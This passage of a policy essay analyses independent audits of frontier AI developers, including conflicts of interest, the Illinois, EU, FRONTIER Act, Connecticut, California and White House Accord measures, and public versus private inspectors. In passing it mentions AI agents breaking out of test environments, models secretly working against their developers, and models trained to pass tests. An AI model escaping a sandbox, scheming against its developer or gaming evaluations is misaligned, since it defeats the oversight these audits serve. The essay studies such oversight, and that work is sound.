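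Insurance also depends on the evidence that audits are supposed to provide. CSIS recommends that governments license independent verification organizations, partly so that insurers can find out whether a customer's claimed safeguards exist. Freedman and Hadfield, writing in *Fortune*, also expect independent verification to make an insurance market possible. Weil may be right that insurers would be more demanding clients for auditors than developers are, but many insurers won't risk their money until somebody produces reliable assessments.

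### Few experts, many connections

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Most people with the relevant expertise work for the developers, so audit organizations often have to recruit former developer staff, and developers can hire them back. An auditor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient, even if a central fund pays her fee.

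Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves between developers and auditors, in both directions. In such a small field, these could noticeably reduce the number of people working. If there were 300 specialists and a tenth of them moved each year, a one-year wait would keep about 30 of them out of work at any time, about as many people as METR employs. Under a narrower rule, a former OpenAI employee could audit Anthropic immediately but would have to wait before auditing OpenAI. She might still favour or resent Anthropic as her old employer's competitor, but the public could at least be told that she used to work at OpenAI.

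The people campaigning for outside audits have their own interests. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include people from Fathom, from Brundage's nonprofit AVERI, and from AIUC, which funds AVERI. The paper recommends that companies, philanthropists and insurers pay for research on auditing, which could bring money to some of the contributors' organisations.

Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which Freedman runs, when he proposed that developers who obtain private certification voluntarily should be protected from some lawsuits. Ball (2025) discloses the fellowship in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Weil reports that Fathom turned the idea into model legislation. According to Digital Watch's summary of a talk, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, a speaker for Fathom proposed that a certified developer should be legally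 presumed to have taken proper care, though its opponents in court could try to rebut this. Developers would benefit from that presumption, so their support for such a system would not show that its audits were strict.

Charitable funding can create conflicts of interest too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary on Substack, claims that Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates developers' safety practices. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first. The commentary also acknowledges that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5 and that its ratings appear rigorous. A funder's investments justify close scrutiny of a rating but do not show that it is wrong.

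These connections don't refute the case for audits, and the Gujarat evidence came from economists who were not trying to sell AI audits. The advocates also disagree with one another. Weil contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* alongside people from AVERI and Fathom, but he opposes letting developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which the system Fathom supports would typically allow.

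## Laws and agreements that call for outside auditors

Weil's objection to letting developers choose and pay their own auditors has had little effect on legislation so far. Nearly every measure that lawmakers have passed or proposed lets the developer hire the auditor. The measures differ more in what the auditor checks, who may read the report and what happens if it is unfavorable.

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was an early attempt to require outside audits. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and show the attorney general the full one on request. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires developers to describe how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require an audit.

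The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure and status | Who needs an auditor | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor checks | What the public sees | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: law, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The developer | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general may sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
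| EU Code of Practice: voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Signatories with the most capable models, with two exceptions | The developer | What the model can do | At most a summary | The developer must take it into account, and the AI Office can step in |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit: bill in committee | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
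| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier: same bill | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, from a licensed list | Whether the company keeps catastrophic risk acceptable | A summary and a redacted report | Recommended fixes and, in an emergency, a government order to stop |
| Connecticut pilot: law | Nobody | The company, from up to five approved bodies | Safety outcomes that the state sets | The certification | No certification, so no help in court |
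| California SB 813 and AB 1405: law, registry due in 2027 | Nobody | The company | Compliance with state law | No general duty to publish | The audit report must set out remedies |
| White House Accord: voluntary | The six companies that signed | The company | Whether the company's controls work | Nothing specified | A board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

### Illinois and the compliance audit

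Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers and the first to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, the same day that developers must have a published safety framework.

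The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the main section of the Act. That section requires developers to follow their frameworks and publish a report with each new model, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and can see unredacted documents, although the developer may make her read them on its premises and restrict her notes.

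This design suits disputes like the one over whether OpenAI followed its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could also catch a summary that mentioned only the reassuring results of a bioweapons test, if the omission was misleading enough.

The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or search its logs, so it does much less about faults that nobody has noticed. If a developer's framework did not commit it to such searches, the auditor could report full compliance while a break-in like Anthropic's remained undiscovered.

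Illinois legislators tried to protect the auditor's independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year, and this freedom to switch was the main source of pressure on auditors in Gujarat. The Act does not provide for random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund or repeat checks. A developer must publish any audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so it would have trouble collecting several reports and publishing only one, but it could still sound out several auditors and hire the most agreeable.

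The developer also redacts the report before it goes to the public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Under the Act, officials who ask for access receive the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes get one. They would have done better to say so plainly, because a regulator cannot judge whether the redactions are justified without seeing what was removed.

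A bad report can lead to a fine only if the attorney general sues over the underlying violation, such as failing to follow the framework. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is small beside the $50 million that the developer in the earlier example could gain by hiding a failed safeguard.

### The EU's outside evaluators

In the European Union, developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators might find a dangerous skill that the company's testers had failed to draw out, which a compliance audit could easily miss. They would be less likely to discover that the company had misdescribed its internal records.

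The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the developer shows that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

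Both exceptions have sensible reasons. Testing every minor update would waste scarce experts' time, and a company cannot hire evaluators if there are none. But the developer itself compares the new model with the earlier one, and it may not know enough to do this well. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic did not yet know about the April break-in. The search exception could also reward a developer for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

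Most of the results go to the AI Office, and developers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. The AI Act applies whether or not a developer signs, with fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

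### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal began as a discussion draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to monitor frontier models. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an IVO that found a serious problem would have told the attorney general, who could have asked a court to intervene.

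On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require yearly compliance audits much like those in Illinois. Its spending test would also cover a heavily funded start-up with few sales, which Illinois's revenue threshold would exclude.

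The largest developers would also have to retain an IVO, licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The IVO would judge both whether the developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. This would close the main gap in a compliance audit, which a developer can pass by promising little. The assessment would also cover models used only internally.

Suppose an IVO found that a developer's monitoring would miss an agent breaking out of a test environment. The IVO would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft that officials had not seen. The developer would have 14 days to respond with a plan, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials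 could see the full version and challenge the redactions.

If the IVO thought the weakness posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the company to stop developing, releasing or using the model. This power goes well beyond those in the June draft, which Fathom had praised for not giving the government a unilateral veto.

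The bill is weaker on problems that are serious but not imminent. Its fines for the largest developers cover refusing access, missing deadlines and misleading officials, but they do not directly cover a developer that answers every letter on time without fixing the problem. Later regulations could require corrective action.

Developers would still choose and pay their IVOs, but some clauses resemble the reforms in Gujarat. The under secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the engineers repeated the auditors' readings. An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had flagged the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. Losing the licence would mean losing all its clients, so an IVO would have more reason to be strict with each of them.

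But the bill would shield IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Weil wants the assessor to lose money when it underestimates a risk, but under this bill it would mostly lose future business. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would otherwise take the job, since a small nonprofit could not survive a single large claim.

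The hardest part may be the standard itself. The bill treats a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it, given how likely and how large each is. A model that would bring $20 billion of benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster would pass if the chance of disaster were 1%, because the expected damage would be $10 billion. At 3%, the expected damage would be $30 billion and the model would fail. No present method can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree.

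The fines would be much larger than the states', because each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A knowingly false statement that stood for a year could bring fines of up to $365 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is $36.5 million, still less than the $50 million gain in the earlier example. At 50%, it is about $180 million, so the audits and the fines would work much better together than separately.

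The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident so that theft of a model's weights and loss of control would both count even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, although the bill does not define loss of control.

In return, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers over risk transparency, auditing and incident reports, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. If Congress passed it soon, Illinois's audits might never take place.

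### Optional certification in Connecticut and California

Connecticut's legislators passed a voluntary pilot in spring 2026 as part of a wider AI law. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs over several years, and a company can ask one of them to check its product against safety outcomes that the state sets. Weil explains that certification would help the company in court but not fully protect it from liability. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study how to license IVOs, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

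Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's laws. An earlier version, which Weil describes as having failed, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. The signed version is much changed and has no such shield. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

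The new law lets auditors apply for official status as IVOs. Its companion, AB 1405, regulates everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law, including IVOs. From 2029, auditors must register before selling such audits in California. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their records for at least ten years. Nobody may audit a subject at a company if they were responsible for that subject there within the past year.

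California has therefore regulated auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). These two laws still allow that, although Newsom has since asked experts whether to place IVOs inside frontier companies.

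Optional certification is more likely to confirm good practice than to uncover bad practice. Careful developers may volunteer, as the unraveling argument suggests, but a developer that expects to fail has no reason to apply, and many customers will not hold the lack of a certificate against it.

SB 813 also directs the state to avoid duplicate work by accepting suitable earlier audits, including SOC 2 reports. This will save companies money, though Mondaq notes that acceptance is not automatic. The allegations against Delve suggest that officials should examine how an auditor produced an earlier report before relying on it.

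Connecticut and California could help the hospital more than the larger laws do. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act limit their audits to catastrophic risk, so an auditor under either could ignore a misleading HealthBench score. Connecticut's pilot concerns products, and California's registered auditors can check compliance with any state law that applies to an AI system. A hospital could ask a supplier for such an audit before buying.

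### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the short text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

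1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent "auditor or evaluator" from outside assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and sees that the company acts on them.

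The wording about hacking clearly reflects the summer's incidents. If an outsider had asked in spring 2026 whether anyone was reviewing the logs of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic might have searched them months earlier. The board committee also matters, because if an unfavorable report reaches only the manager who caused the problem, that manager may not pass it on.

But nobody can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, supervising agency or technical standard for the audits. It also does not require companies to publish anything. Avani Desai, who has a commercial interest because her firm sells AI assurance, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*), which the Accord does not specify.

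The White House followed up with a government task force, which began work in mid-October and has a working group on the Accord led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing (CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). Those agencies might pursue a company that lied about having an auditor, but failing to hire one would not break the law.

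On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the standards are due. The companies could usefully ask for their help, but an auditor who designs a control will find it harder to criticise later. The White House task force's 120-day term ends around 12 February, so it may not last long enough to read the first audits.

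OpenAI is the only signatory that appears to have named outside assessors and tied them to the Accord. In November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developer and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Anthropic had already given METR employee-level access in October. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, do not seem to have made comparable announcements.

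Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI kept too much control over the assessment. OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo talks to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI also conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these points come largely from the companies' own announcements.

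Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. It will help OpenAI find faults in models during training, and ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That work may well make the models safer. But if Goodfire later vouched for their alignment, it would be judging something it had helped to build, which California's new law forbids registered auditors to do.

### Private verifiers or government inspectors

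The FRONTIER Act and the Connecticut pilot draw on what Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", in which the government decides how safe AI has to be and licensed private bodies compete to check whether developers meet that standard. Dean Ball has argued for a version that he likens to bank supervision. Both versions start from the problem that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. A private verifier can pay higher salaries than an agency and change its tests without waiting for new legislation.

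Fathom adds that the company that builds a model, the body that tests it and the authority that sets the standard should be separate. It would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It also praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field" (Fathom).

This safeguard works best for common failures. If certified chatbots keep giving patients bad advice, the state can soon see which verifier approved them. With a catastrophic risk, the first sign that a verifier's work has failed may be the catastrophe itself, so officials would have to judge the verifier's methods in advance. That takes much of the expertise the system was supposed to let them do without. Supporters can fairly reply that judging a test plan is easier than writing one, and that several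 competing plans would give officials something to compare.

Others want more direct government control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks were not enough. He wants the government to be able to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. A government inspector does not depend on fees from the developer, can see classified information about threats and can use a legal order if the company refuses to cooperate. Unlike a private verifier, she also answers to people the public can vote out.

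Political pressure is still a risk. Trump recently praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. An inspector working for an administration that holds that view might find it hard to stop a release.

Developers also disagree about how outside audits should work. Fathom reports that Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, and that it called for pooled funding for evaluators and safeguards against developers choosing lenient ones. OpenAI's proposal from the same period would have let developers hire their own auditors and given the government only an advisory role. Fathom is a campaign group summarising other people's plans, but the contrast suggests that not all frontier developers want the weakest possible checks.

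The choice between private and public inspectors depends largely on who has the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act has private bodies do the testing but gives that power to the secretary of commerce. This division seems reasonable, as long as the IVO's report reaches officials before the developer can influence it.

### Are mandates premature?

Some people accept that outsiders should check developers but doubt that auditors are ready to do so. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase used in accounting, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on any such standards. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that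 a federal standards body published in 2023 and is now updating.

Requiring outside audits too early could do harm, because auditors might settle on whichever tests were easiest to defend, and developers would then train their models to pass them.

Staffing is another difficulty. If ten developers each needed a team of 15, the audits would occupy 150 people, or half of a field of 300 specialists. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

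Legislators have allowed some time for auditors to prepare. Illinois gave them about 18 months, and the FRONTIER Act's duty to retain an IVO would not begin until a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client. A firm date also gives people a reason to train as auditors, which they may not do while developers can choose whether to be audited.

The objection is also stronger against some audits than others. Even without a mature science of evaluation, an auditor can count how often a developer ran a test, compare a published score with the log and ask whether anybody searched for incidents. Illinois mostly calls for this kind of work. Certifying that a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe takes much better tests than anyone has now, and IVOs could have to start doing so about 18 months after the FRONTIER Act became law.
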